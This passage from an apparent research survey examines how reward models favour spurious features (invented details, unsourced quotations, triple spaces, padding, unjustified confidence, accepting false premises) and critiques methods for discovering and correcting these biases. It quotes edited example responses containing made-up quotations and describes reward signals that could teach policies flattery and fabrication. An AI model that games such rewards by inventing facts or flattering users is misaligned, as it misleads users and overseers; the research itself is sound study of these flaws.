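Another topic covers questions about plausible events that never happened. One user asks whether a newspaper, the Continental Times, corrected a poll only on its website. The original response says it can't provide information about specific newspaper articles. The edited response adds that editor-in-chief Jane Doe said "That's false." The quotation has no source, and the rewriter made up the editor.

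The search described this attribute as a brief quotation from a named official or agency. Wang and colleagues suspected that quotations were one instance of a broader pattern, so they wrote a more general attribute by hand: specific, invented details about the event that are not obviously wrong. They wrote it before they saw the test results, so they didn't tailor it to the data. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 (± 0.51), about twice as much as the quotations did, but the judge model preferred the edited response only 15.6% of the time.

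A developer who took the original description literally might filter unsourced quotations out of the training data and leave the preference for invented facts unchanged. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend reading the edited pairs at the end of a search. They also speculate that such a preference helps explain why language models learn to sound more convincing during training.

The broader description may still be too narrow. Invented details make an evasive answer more specific and seemingly more responsive, and Skywork-V2-8B may reward those qualities whether or not the details are true. An event that never happened has no true details to compare with, but a test could use questions about real events, adding true details to an evasive answer in one version and false details in another. The difference between the two rewards would show whether falsehood affects the score.

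### Checks on the edited pairs

Wang and colleagues checked whether the rewriters had made the intended edits. GPT-5-mini found the attribute in at least 91.8% of the edited responses for 16 of the 17 candidates, and in 77.3% for the remaining one, the long TikTok bullet points. It also graded the edits from 1 to 10 for changing only the intended attribute, and 95% to 99% of each rewriter's edits received a 9 or 10. Finally, a language model guessed the attribute from pairs of original and edited responses, and a second model rated 93% of the guesses as essentially or exactly right.

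The last check is the most convincing, because guesses would often be wrong if the rewriters had made other noticeable changes. The grades are less informative. GPT-5-mini was one of the three rewriters, so it graded some of its own edits. The grading instructions also allow any change needed to add the attribute, so a refusal that has tripled in length can still get a 10.

Some of the edits are also clumsy. In a response about getting into a cinema without paying, a rewriter attached the common mistakes to the previous sentence with a vertical bar. In another, about a video game, the rewriter turned a statement about being unable to verify the information into a quotation from the game's developer. Such clumsiness lowers $J(A)$, so an attribute may look worse to the judge model than it would in a response written with it from the start.

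### Does it help to vary attributes over several rounds?

A simpler search would propose many attributes at once, test them all and keep the best. Wang and colleagues call this best-of-N and compared it with two versions of their loop. All three searches tested 320 attributes per topic:

| Search | First proposals | Variations per attribute | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 64 | 4 | 5 |
| Intermediate | 64 | 8 | 3 |
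| Best-of-N | 64 | 4, all written before any test | 1 |

To score a search, they needed a measure that favours strong biases without counting the same bias repeatedly under different names. They took the attributes whose judge win rate was below a threshold, sorted them by $R$ from high to low, and represented each description as a vector $e_i$ of length 1, so that similar descriptions have a product $\langle e_i,e_j\rangle$ near 1. The score is

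$$\sum_i R(A_i)\,\Big(1-\max_{j<i}\,\langle e_i,e_j\rangle\Big)$$

The strongest attribute counts in full. If the next one has an $R$ of 1.5 and a similarity of 0.8 to the first, it adds $1.5\times0.2=0.3$. With a similarity of 0.2, it would add 1.2.

In general, the deep search performed best and best-of-N performed worst. But each search ran only once, and only six topics produced any attributes that passed the filters. Wang and colleagues say that firm conclusions would require more runs.

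The deep search's advantage over best-of-N could also come from repeated testing. In the deep search, an attribute from the first round has to survive five tests on fresh batches of prompts, while best-of-N tests each attribute once. Repeated testing weeds out attributes that scored well by luck, so the deep search could send better candidates to the final test even if the test results did nothing to improve the variations. Testing the best of the 320 again, without varying them further, would separate the two effects. The triple spaces are better evidence for working in rounds, since no sampled response contained them and the search reached them by modifying a typo three times.

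### Planted biases

A search that finds some biases may still miss many others. To estimate how much their search misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases and checked whether the first step of the loop proposed them. They used three attributes that a program can detect without error: opening with a word such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. They used the scores of one reward model to imitate both a reward model that favors the attribute and a judge model that doesn't. When a response had the attribute, they added a bonus $b$ to its score for the first and subtracted $b$ for the second. They also added random noise to both scores to represent the effects of all other attributes.

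The language model still proposed the planted attribute when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the language model doesn't only propose attributes that separate high scores from low ones. It seems to list any noticeable features of the responses, and the later tests identify which ones matter.

Detection depended heavily on how common the attribute was. It was best when a fair share of the responses had the attribute and a fair share lacked it, and it fell when nearly all or nearly none had it. Each point on the curve comes from ten attempts, so a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

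Wang and colleagues conclude from this that their search has probably not missed any obvious and pervasive bias. This is reasonable for features as visible as headers and lists. The experiment provides little evidence about subtle ones, such as selective omission of facts, and it covers only the first step, so later filtering could still remove a planted bias. Wang and colleagues expect that more biases remain to be found, given that 13 of the 20 topics yielded none.

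### A disagreement between two models

The procedure doesn't require the judge model to be right. Wang and colleagues point out that the same search works for any two models and finds attributes that one favors and the other disfavors. Swapping the roles of Skywork-V2-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would produce a list of Claude's "biases", with Skywork as the standard.

This hardly matters for triple spaces, because no reader wants them. The advice to see a mental health professional is more debatable. The judge model usually preferred responses without it, perhaps because suggesting therapy to someone who asked about contrails is condescending. A clinician might disagree and regard the higher reward as correct. He and colleagues avoid this dependence on the judge model by looking for biases only where the reward model's choice contradicts a human preference.

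The cost of the judge model also limited the experiments to the Skywork-V2 family, with prompts that a language model wrote, so the biases in the table may be specific to that family. But people can find new biases in other reward models without such a search, as Fein and colleagues did when they discovered preferences related to the order of answers and to the styles of particular language models.

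### Searching for failures instead of attributes

The guided search of Pathmanathan and Huang, which they published at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, doesn't need a list of attributes either, but it looks for individual responses that a reward model scores wrongly. Let $y_{<i}$ be the text so far and $\pi$ the policy that proposes the next tokens. To build a good response $y'$ with too low a score, the search picks the proposed token $v$ that minimises

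$$r(x,[y_{<i},v])-\alpha\log\pi(v\mid x,y_{<i})$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between a low reward and fluent text. The published formula has a plus sign before the second term, which is presumably a misprint, because minimising it would favour unlikely tokens. The reward model has to score unfinished responses, although it learned from finished ones. Pathmanathan and Huang accept this as an imperfect shortcut, because averaging over all possible endings would take far too much computation.

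As in the search for biases, the reward alone can't show that a response is a failure, so Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check whether $y'$ was still good.

The two searches cover different kinds of responses. A policy's most likely next tokens will almost never include two extra spaces, so the guided search was very unlikely to find the triple-space bias. But each failure it finds consists of tokens that were likely under some policy, which makes it more plausible that a policy in training would produce something similar. Wang and colleagues' rewriters can add anything that a language model can describe, including things that no policy would produce.

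The guided search doesn't explain the failures it finds, but the loop of Wang and colleagues could help identify their causes. The loop's first step can only propose attributes that occur in the sampled responses, and it works best when those attributes are neither rare nor universal. Neither paper combines the two methods, but if the sample mixed ordinary responses with failures from a guided search, it would contain far more of the features that mislead the reward model. The later steps could then test each feature on edited pairs.

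## Can a language model be trained to say what a reward model prefers?

All the methods so far need new edits and new scores for every question about a reward model. The alternative is to run many experiments once and train a language model on the results, so that it can explain new choices without further editing. He and colleagues did this for single comparisons. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (2026), Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write one description of a whole reward model. Both trained models got better at what their training rewarded, but a model can do well on either measure without identifying the cause of a choice.

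### Learning from tested explanations

The explainer in *RewardExplainer* is an open language model with 4 to 12 billion parameters. It is given a prompt, two responses, and which response the reward model scored higher, and it lists a few attributes that might explain the choice. These are much narrower than the fifteen attributes of Jiang and colleagues. A typical one is "Restates the original equation before solving it."

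In the first of two training stages, GPT-4o writes such lists for 4,825 comparisons, and the explainer learns to imitate them. These lists are only plausible guesses, because the ranking is GPT-4o's only information about the reward model.

The second stage tests the guesses. For each of 4,000 comparisons, the explainer writes four different lists, and a program removes near-duplicates. A rewriter then adds each attribute $a$ to the rejected response $y^-$ and removes it from the chosen response $y^+$. The attribute passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it:

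$$r(x,y^-_{+a})>r(x,y^-)\qquad\text{and}\qquad r(x,y^+_{-a})<r(x,y^+)$$

The attributes that pass form a good list $M^+$, and an equal number of the others form a bad list $M^-$. The explainer then trains on both with a standard technique called direct preference optimisation, which minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(M^+)}{\pi_0(M^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(M^-)}{\pi_0(M^-)}\right]\right)$$

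Here $\pi(M)$ is the probability that the explainer writes list $M$ for this comparison, $\pi_0(M)$ is the same probability before the second stage, and $\beta$ is a constant set to 0.1. The formula has the same form as the loss for training a reward model, but uses the change in log-probability instead of the score. Minimising it makes the explainer more likely to write lists that pass the test and less likely to write lists that fail.

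In one published example, the prompt asks for the solution of $2v-24+26=0$. RM-Mistral-7B gave 4.81 to a response that works through several steps and arrives at $v=24$, and 2.39 to a response that only states $v=4$. Both are wrong, since $v=-1$. The explainer's output included the step-by-step explanation as a reason for the choice. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.31, and removing them from the long answer lowered its score by 3.59. So RM-Mistral-7B seems to have rewarded the appearance of worked steps, even though the first step contains a mistake.

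### How many attributes would pass by chance?

He and colleagues evaluated the explainer on 300 new comparisons, with three attributes for each. The table gives the share of attributes that passed in both directions, for the explainer built on Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the three language models they trained:

| Source of the attributes | FsfairX | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
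| The fifteen attributes | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| Explainer after the first stage | 32% | 27% | 38% |
| Explainer after the second stage | 48% | 41% | 43% |

Preference training helped with all three reward models, though the gain on RM-Mistral-7B was only 5 percentage points. Three training runs on RM-Mistral-7B gave results between 43% and 44%, so the gain isn't a fluke of one run. But more than half of the attributes the trained explainer names still fail.

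Any change in score counts, however small, and even an irrelevant edit raises or lowers the score slightly, so some attributes will pass by luck. If each direction were an independent toss of a fair coin, 25% of attributes would pass in both directions. The fifteen attributes do slightly worse than chance, and the trained explainer does about twice as well as chance on FsfairX.

But irrelevant edits may not behave like fair coins. The test starts with a low-scoring response and a high-scoring one, and almost any edit might pull both scores towards the middle. If irrelevant edits raised the rejected response's score 70% of the time and lowered the chosen one's 70% of the time, 49% of attributes would pass, as many as with the trained explainer. If irrelevant edits instead tended to damage every response, lowering scores 80% of the time, only $0.2\times0.8=16\%$ would pass. The simplest way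 to find the real figure is to make random edits and score the results. He and colleagues made random edits to compare the quality of different rewriting procedures, but they don't report rewards for them.

The published rates for each direction do allow a closer look. On FsfairX they imply the following split:

| Source of the attributes | Passed both | Only adding worked | Only removing worked | Failed both |
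|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fifteen attributes | 21% | 6% | 7% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 10% | 8% | 46% |
| Explainer after the first stage | 32% | 13% | 10% | 45% |
| Explainer after the second stage | 48% | 17% | 10% | 25% |

If each attribute had an independent 50% chance of passing in each direction, every column would be 25%. The last column is far larger than that for everything except the fully trained explainer, and chance alone wouldn't explain why so many attributes fail in both directions. Some may describe the difference backwards, naming something the rejected response does more of. Others may never have been tested, because a language model first discards attributes that don't clearly distinguish the two responses. Nearly all of the explainer's percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 900, which is three attributes for each of 300 comparisons. This suggests that the discarded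 attributes stay in the total and count as failures.

The improvement from 32% to 48% may therefore mostly reflect the explainer learning to name attributes that one response clearly has and the other clearly lacks. The share of attributes for which neither adding nor removing worked fell from 45% to 25%. But of the attributes for which adding worked, the share for which removing also worked was 72% before preference training and 74% after it (for GPT-4o it was 78%). This share should have risen noticeably if training had taught the explainer a lot about which differences FsfairX responds to. Naming clear differences is still a real improvement, since an explanation that doesn't do so is useless, but it depends more on reading two texts carefully than on knowing what FsfairX prefers.

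### Was the comparison with the fifteen attributes fair?

Jiang and colleagues score an edit for each attribute before reporting which ones mattered. In the version that He and colleagues tested, GPT-4o reads the two responses and picks three of the fifteen attributes in advance, without using the reward model's scores. The selection is therefore GPT-4o's guess rather than an experimental result.

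The trained explainer can't make edits at test time either, so both methods have to explain a new comparison from the text alone. This makes the test a reasonable comparison of what can be learned without editing. But neither the test nor the low quality scores that He and colleagues report for Jiang and colleagues' method is a fair way to judge the explanations that method would give with its edits. A fairer test would make all thirty edits, select the three attributes with the largest effects, and then check those three with new edits by a different rewriter.

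Attribute names also have a disadvantage here because a name like "complexity" doesn't indicate whether the reward model prefers more of it or less. A judge model graded each list from 0 to 2 for describing the difference in the right direction. On FsfairX, the fifteen attributes scored 0.49 and GPT-4o's own descriptions scored 1.23. Jiang and colleagues would supply the direction by reporting how the edit changed the reward model's score.

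### What happens when the test is also the training signal

He et al. use the two-way test both to select the training lists and to evaluate the trained explainer. They reduce the risk of circularity by evaluating on new comparisons and with a different rewriter, GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5.4-mini, so the explainer has not just memorised which attributes passed.

A subtler risk is that training may favour vague descriptions over accurate ones. The test judges an attribute by what a rewriter does with it, so training favours descriptions that lead to effective edits, and a vague description gives the rewriter more freedom to change other things. In another example, someone asks how many legs a MacBook has, and the rejected response answers that it typically has four. The explainer suggested that the reward model prefers a response that "Clarifies the context or analogy to avoid misunderstanding",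 and adding this raised the score by 5.56. It would be hard to clarify a response about a MacBook's legs without casting doubt on the claim that it has four, so much of the increase may be a reward for correcting the error. Removing the clarification from the chosen response, which was already correct, lowered its score by only 0.33. The attribute passes in both directions, and the result does not show that one effect is about seventeen times the size of the other.

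Requiring a minimum change in score would make the test harder to pass by luck and would discourage attributes that matter in only one direction.

### Predicting a choice that is already in the input

He and colleagues also report that the explanations predict the reward model's choices. A judge model receives the two responses in random order, along with one attribute from the explanation, and picks the response that fits the attribute better. Ties are allowed but count as wrong. With the trained explainer's attributes, the judge model picked the response FsfairX preferred 92% of the time, up from 74% before preference training. GPT-4o's attributes and the fifteen attributes both gave about 74%.

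The 92% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the explainer's input includes the ranking that the judge model has to recover. If the chosen response mentions a Labrador and the rejected one mentions a poodle, "mentions a Labrador" would let the judge model recover the ranking every time, even if the breed has no effect on the reward model's score. The test shows that the attribute is easy to recognise and belongs to the right response, but not that it affected the score.

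Researchers who study explanations of language models have long dealt with this problem. They call a model simulatable if an observer can predict its outputs, and they ask how much an explanation helps. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) counts an explanation as leaking if the observer can recover the model's answer from the explanation alone. Even good explanations often leak, and those that people wrote for two well-known datasets did so about 85% and 97% of the time. The method therefore groups explanations by whether they leak, measures how much they improve prediction within each group, and averages the two results, instead of penalising leaks.

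A second remedy is to test the explanation on a case it wasn't written for. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has an observer predict a model's answer to a new question about the same context, once without the explanation and once with it. The difference is the explanation's contribution. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also requires a baseline without the explanation, because a good observer can often predict the answer anyway. For a reward model, the observer would read the explanation of one comparison and then predict the model's choice between two other responses, or the effect of a new edit. RewardExplainer hasn't been tested this way.

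Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Would this change your answer?* on language models that explain their own behaviour, and their results give some reason for caution. They first had a language model look for surprising behaviour in other models' responses and investigate it by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the function's parameters `max` and `min` were renamed `a` and `b`. Karvonen and colleagues then trained two language models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of explanations based on such experiments. Observers used the trained models' explanations to predict the effects of edits on new cases. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

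The smaller model had also learned a stock answer. In one test, it had to judge a moral dispute, and the prompt included the user's own opinion. The trained model gave this opinion as the reason for its verdict 84% of the time when the opinion had changed the verdict, and 82% of the time when it had made no difference.

An explainer of reward models could also learn to give a stock answer. Many reward models score clear structure and direct answers highly, so an explainer that always named those two attributes would often be right. The three attributes given for one comparison almost always differ from one another, as He and colleagues checked, but that doesn't show that the explanations vary much between comparisons. Testing each comparison with attributes written for a different one would show how well a stock answer could do.

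Training on a simpler task went better. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same two models to answer yes or no to whether an edit would change their behaviour, and the improvement carried over to kinds of prompts that weren't in the training data. They also found that a model trained on another model's behaviour predicted it as well as that other model did after the same training. This is encouraging for reward models, which output only a number, so something else has to explain their scores. An explainer could learn to predict whether an edit raises a score, and checking each answer would take only two scores, whereas Karvonen and colleagues needed dozens of sampled responses.

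Success on a narrow test can still be misleading. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains language models so that an observer who reads their written reasoning can predict how they would respond to a changed prompt. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the method gained 35 percentage points when the change removed a planted hint, but only 2 on a more general set of questions.

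### Six suspected biases in RM-Mistral-7B

To look for biases, He and colleagues had the explainer describe 50 of RM-Mistral-7B's choices. They kept an attribute only if people had preferred the other response and the attribute had passed the two-way test. Another language model, GPT-5.5, then grouped the remaining attributes and filtered out those that looked like real improvements. Six suspected biases were left:

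| Suspected bias | What the response does |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | repeats the same content at greater length |
| Polished prestige style | uses formal or technical wording to seem more expert |
| Contextual mirroring | restates details or feelings from the user's message |
| Scope broadening | adds related topics that the user didn't ask about |
| Assertive decisiveness | sounds more definite than the content justifies |
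| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | adds precise confidence figures or ranges |

He and colleagues illustrate all six with a question about a model whose expected accuracy is around 70%. The plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy." The version for assertive decisiveness replaces "can" with "should". The version for quantified uncertainty adds a claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence", which has no basis in the question.

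At least three of the six biases were in the explainer's training from the beginning, so the list is less of a discovery than it seems. The instructions for GPT-4o in the first training stage already include unnecessary length, redundancy, formatting, prestige language, confidence and validation as shortcuts that a reward model might take. About a fifth of the training comparisons also came from datasets built around known weaknesses of reward models. Scope broadening and invented confidence figures are more interesting because neither appears in the GPT-4o instructions.

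Each bias also rests on little evidence. If RM-Mistral-7B disagreed with people on 15 of the 50 comparisons, that would leave 45 attributes, of which about 20 would pass the two-way test, or three or four per bias. An attribute can raise the reward of a response that people rejected without being the reason they rejected it. For example, people may have liked the polished wording but disliked a factual error. Whether the wording counts as spurious then depends on GPT-5.5's judgment.

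The list also includes opposite preferences, since RM-Mistral-7B supposedly rewards both unjustified certainty and carefully stated uncertainty. A longer list of fifteen general preferences, which He and colleagues compiled from 100 comparisons, has a similar pair. RM-Mistral-7B favours plain answers with little extra commentary, but it sometimes favours "added explanatory bulk". Both can be true for different prompts, just as Skywork-V2-8B rewards triple spaces on some topics and penalises them on others. But the description then has to specify the prompts, or it will fit whatever the reward model chooses. Measuring the average treatment effect of each of the six preferences separately by topic would settle this, but He and colleagues went straight to retraining RM-Mistral-7B against them.

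### From many explanations to one set of rules

Someone who wants to know what a reward model generally prefers could collect explanations of single choices, as He and colleagues did for their lists. The other approach is to write down general rules and check how many choices they reproduce. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, introduced it for datasets of preferences. The name refers to Constitutional AI, in which developers write principles and a language model applies them to judge responses. Findeis and colleagues start from the judgments and look for the principles. They want a list $c$ of at most $n$ principles such that a judge model with this list agrees as often as possible with the original choices:

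$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\,p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |c|\le n$$

Here $p_o$ are the original choices and $p_M(c)$ are those of the judge model $M$ when it follows $c$.

A language model reads comparisons one at a time and suggests principles that might explain them, such as "select the more polite output". The program clusters the suggestions and keeps one from each cluster. A judge model then applies each remaining principle separately to the whole dataset. For each comparison, it either picks the response that the principle favors or marks the principle as irrelevant. The program discards principles that are more often wrong than right or that rarely apply, and keeps the best $n$. The testing and filtering steps mattered most, and removing them lowered agreement on every dataset tested.

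OpenAI's method, ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), differs in two main ways. It describes the choices of a reward model instead of those of people, and it trains the model that writes the rules. The rules form a rubric, a list of grading criteria with instructions for combining them. ARGO looks for the rubric that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\Big[\text{KL}\big(\text{rm}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x),\ \text{llm}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,\text{rubric})\big)\Big]$$

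The first term in the brackets is the reward model's probability that $y_1$ is the better response, and the second is the judge model's probability when it follows the rubric. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another. For two options with probabilities $p$ and $q$ for the first, it is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If the reward model gives the first response 0.8 and the judge model gives it 0.7, the divergence is about 0.03. If the judge model gives it 0.3, the divergence is about 0.53. If the reward model gives it 0.52 and the judge model gives it 0.48, the divergence is only about 0.003, although the two models prefer different responses. Counting disagreements would treat the last two cases alike, but this objective gives more weight to choices where the reward model is confident.

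Training repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics.
2. A judge model applies each rubric to a set of comparisons, and the program measures how closely its preferences match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the ones that scored well.
4. The program reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the writer's instructions to reflect what worked.

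### Two groups of users, two rubrics

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two OpenAI reward models. One learned from population A, people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other from population B, experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies.

One of the best rubrics for population A ranks relevance first, concrete results such as code, lists or names second, and accuracy fourth. It describes concrete results as "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies." It also favours accepting the user's premise and using a confident, affirming tone, and it may penalise declining to guess. The rubric for population B favours accurate responses that give exactly what the user requested with few extras. It penalises invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email, and it favours refusals of under 60 words.

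Sodhi and colleagues see mild sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree, in the first rubric, and warn that training a policy on such a reward model could amplify it. They may well be right, but the contrast between the rubrics reflects more than the two groups' preferences, because the groups also saw different prompts and responses, as Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge. If ordinary users more often ask for code and lists, a rubric for their comparisons will mention code and lists even if both groups have the same taste. Using both reward models to score one shared set of comparisons would remove the difference in prompts and responses.

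ARGO also described a reward model that scores the appearance of web pages. Its rubrics gave the most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In the published example, the reward model preferred a better-looking page with broken buttons.

### What should 76% agreement be compared with?

Sodhi and colleagues found that, for population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's choices reached about 76% agreement on new comparisons, while rubrics trained directly on the users' choices reached about 64%. They attribute the difference to the reward model smoothing out the noise in individual human choices, which gives the rubric writer a cleaner signal.

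The size of the gap depends on what the rubrics had to match. If both kinds had to match the reward model, the rubrics trained on its choices had an obvious advantage. If each kind had to match its own training signal, the 64% partly reflects how inconsistent people are, since no rubric can predict random choices. In either case, the gap doesn't show that rubrics trained on the reward model's choices better describe what users want.

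The more important omission is that Sodhi and colleagues don't report a judge model's agreement without a rubric. Language models already have preferences much like those of the people who rate chatbots. When Findeis and colleagues tried their method on ordinary human preferences, a judge model agreed with people about as often with the extracted principles as without them, and GPT-4o agreed slightly less often with them. Some unknown part of the 76% is therefore due to the judge model rather than the rubric.

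The rise in agreement during training is doubtful evidence that the rubrics matter, because the rubrics for population B also became less restrictive. Early ones contained many rigid rules, such as capping the overall score at 3 for any response with an invented reference. Later ones dropped most of these rules and left the judge model to weigh the criteria itself. Agreement could therefore have risen because the rubrics interfered less with the judge model's own preferences, in which case an empty rubric might do almost as well.

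Findeis and colleagues found a good way around this problem. They reversed every human choice in their data, which made the judge model's own preferences a handicap. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time without principles and 66% of the time with principles extracted from 65 comparisons, so the principles clearly carried information that the judge model lacked. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same principles, which shows that the figure also depends on the judge model's ability to follow instructions. The equivalent for ARGO would be to report agreement only for comparisons in which the reward model and an uninstructed judge model disagree. A developer would also expect to find the reward model's peculiarities in those comparisons.

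### A correct prediction for the wrong reason

Suppose that a reward model always picks the longer response, and that in 90 of 100 comparisons the longer response also contains more examples. The rule "prefer the response with more examples" would match 90 of the reward model's choices, even though examples have no effect on the reward model's score. A rubric writer that produced this rule would earn a high score for it. Someone who then used the rule to correct the reward model would target examples instead of length.

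The same difficulty arises with real data. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle "provides a numbered list format" on 648 human comparisons. It was relevant to about 12% of them, and it matched the human choice in 73% of those cases. People may like numbered lists, or the responses with lists may have been better organised and more complete in other ways. Findeis and colleagues state that their method can't show causes and that several sets of principles may fit the same data equally well.

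Tests on sampled text can also miss errors about rare attributes. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined explanations that GPT-4 had written for single neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. Each explanation had a score for how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity on a few samples of text. If a neuron responds only to "2000", an explanation that lists both "2000" and "2001" will usually get a perfect score, because "2001" rarely appears in the samples. Huang and colleagues took 300 explanations with very high scores and tested them on texts chosen to expose such errors. On average, only 64% of the texts that should have activated the neuron according to the explanations did so. Similarly, a rubric could match Skywork-V2-8B's choices perfectly without mentioning triple spaces if none of the tested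 responses contained them.

Huang and colleagues then replaced a neuron's activity with its activity on a different input, to see whether GPT-2 XL's output changed as the explanation implied. They found little or no causal effect. A neuron can respond to years without the model using it to work out which year comes next. Similarly, a rubric can describe something that accompanies high rewards without describing what causes them.

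Another weakness of ARGO is that its agreement score measures the rubric as a whole. A false line has little effect on the score if the judge model seldom applies it, so the biases listed at the end of a rubric may include some that didn't help to predict choices. Findeis and colleagues avoid this problem by testing each principle separately. Deleting a rubric's lines one at a time would be an easy way to find which ones affect the judge model's predictions, but even those lines may only track a correlation in the reward model's choices.

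Sodhi and colleagues also say that a single rubric may be too coarse for a reward model that handles very different tasks. They don't know whether a policy trained with an edited rubric would lose the unwanted behaviour, and they propose training such policies to find out. That would test whether a rubric can replace a reward model, not whether it describes the original one correctly.

Describing a reward model correctly requires testing it on edited responses. Each line of a rubric is a guess about the whole reward model, and most lines can be tested this way. To test the line about accepting the user's premise, a rewriter could take responses to questions with a false premise and produce two versions of each, one that accepts the premise and one that gently corrects it, with the same length and tone. If the reward model for population A scores the first version higher, the rubric has identified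 something that affects the reward. If the scores are the same, the agreeable responses in OpenAI's data were probably preferred for some other reason.

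## What do methods that look inside the reward model add?

The methods so far submit text to a reward model and read its scores. When a developer publishes the model itself, researchers can also see its vocabulary and its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving the text and producing the score. They can then make a new kind of contrast by leaving the response unchanged, removing one component of the activations, and checking whether the score changes. Because the response isn't rewritten, its wording can't change by accident, but removing part of an activation can have other side effects.

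### Scoring every one-token answer

Limiting responses to a single token makes an exhaustive search possible. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This contrasts each token with all the others in a model's vocabulary, which has about 128,000 tokens for the models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

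Christian and colleagues found that a reward model with 2 billion parameters gave scores above 4 to "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder", and below −9 to "Hitler", "murderers" and "ransomware". Reward models ranked words very differently, even when they came from the same developer. The models also overvalued common tokens and gave low scores to some words for groups of people, including "homosexuals" and "Jews". The researchers suggest that training against harmful content may have caused these low scores.

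The search doesn't need a language model to propose attributes, and it covers every token for a given prompt. But it shows how a word scores as a whole answer, which may differ from its effect in a sentence. The 2-billion-parameter model gave "blacks" and "pathologist" the same score, −9.25. A prejudice against pathologists is unlikely, so a low score may partly mean that the word is an odd answer to this question. A better test of bias would compare scores for the same sentence written about many groups.

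A single token also can't be padded or badly organised, so the search can't detect most of the attributes discussed so far. One-token answers are presumably rare in preference data, so the data constrain their scores poorly. Christian and colleagues extended the search to longer sequences, using an algorithm that swaps tokens to raise or lower the score, and report similar biases, but these sequences are still extreme cases because they were chosen for their scores.

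### Removing one direction

To study ordinary responses, Fein and colleagues turned to the activations. Let $h$ be the list of numbers that a reward model has computed for the last token of a response, just before the output layer. They averaged $h$ over verbose correct answers to school maths questions, averaged it over concise correct answers to the same questions, and subtracted the second average from the first. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction $p$ that stands for verbosity. Their correction, mechanistic reward shaping, removes the part of $h$ that lies along $p$:

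$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

The output layer usually computes a weighted sum, $r=w\cdot h+b$. The corrected score is then

$$r'=r-(p\cdot h)(p\cdot w)$$

So the correction removes everything the direction contributed to the score, including any information about correctness.

Fein and colleagues tested three models from Skywork's V2 series, one from the research institute AllenAI, and v2, the small OpenAssistant model that Jiang and colleagues studied. Each maths question had an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a verbose correct answer (477 words). The table shows how often the correct answer scored higher than the incorrect one, before and after the correction:

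| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant v2 | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

V2 couldn't tell right from wrong when the answers were of similar length, so its 83.7% score when the correct answer was verbose came from a preference for length. The four newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose, and Fein and colleagues think the models' developers overcorrected for length. However, an 8-billion-parameter language model wrote the verbose versions, and any mistakes it introduced would also have lowered the newer models' scores.

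A correction learned from maths answers doesn't necessarily suit other text. On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of task, all five models gave higher scores to longer responses on average. The correlation between length and score was 0.61 for v2 and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the other four, which had penalised verbose maths answers. The correction lowered v2's correlation to 0.07 but raised that of AllenAI's model from 0.37 to 0.44. These are naive correlations, which *RATE* found to exaggerate length bias. Still, a correction that adds reward to long answers based on maths questions will do the same on every other kind of task.

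The method worked better when Fein and colleagues derived new directions from the same kind of prompts they tested on. With 64 responses per prompt, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

### Hedged answers and the order of options

To test for overconfidence, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. When the correct answer had this hedge and the incorrect one didn't, the five models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. Removing the direction for hedging brought this drop close to zero.

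The correction also made the preference for unhedged answers depend on whether the reward model could answer the question. Skywork's Llama model originally preferred the unhedged version of a correct answer to an exam question more than 98% of the time, whether or not it ranked the answers to that question correctly. After the correction, it preferred the unhedged version 65% of the time when it ranked the answers correctly and 34% when it didn't. This is closer to what a developer would want, but the model also lost much of its sensible preference for direct answers on questions it gets right.

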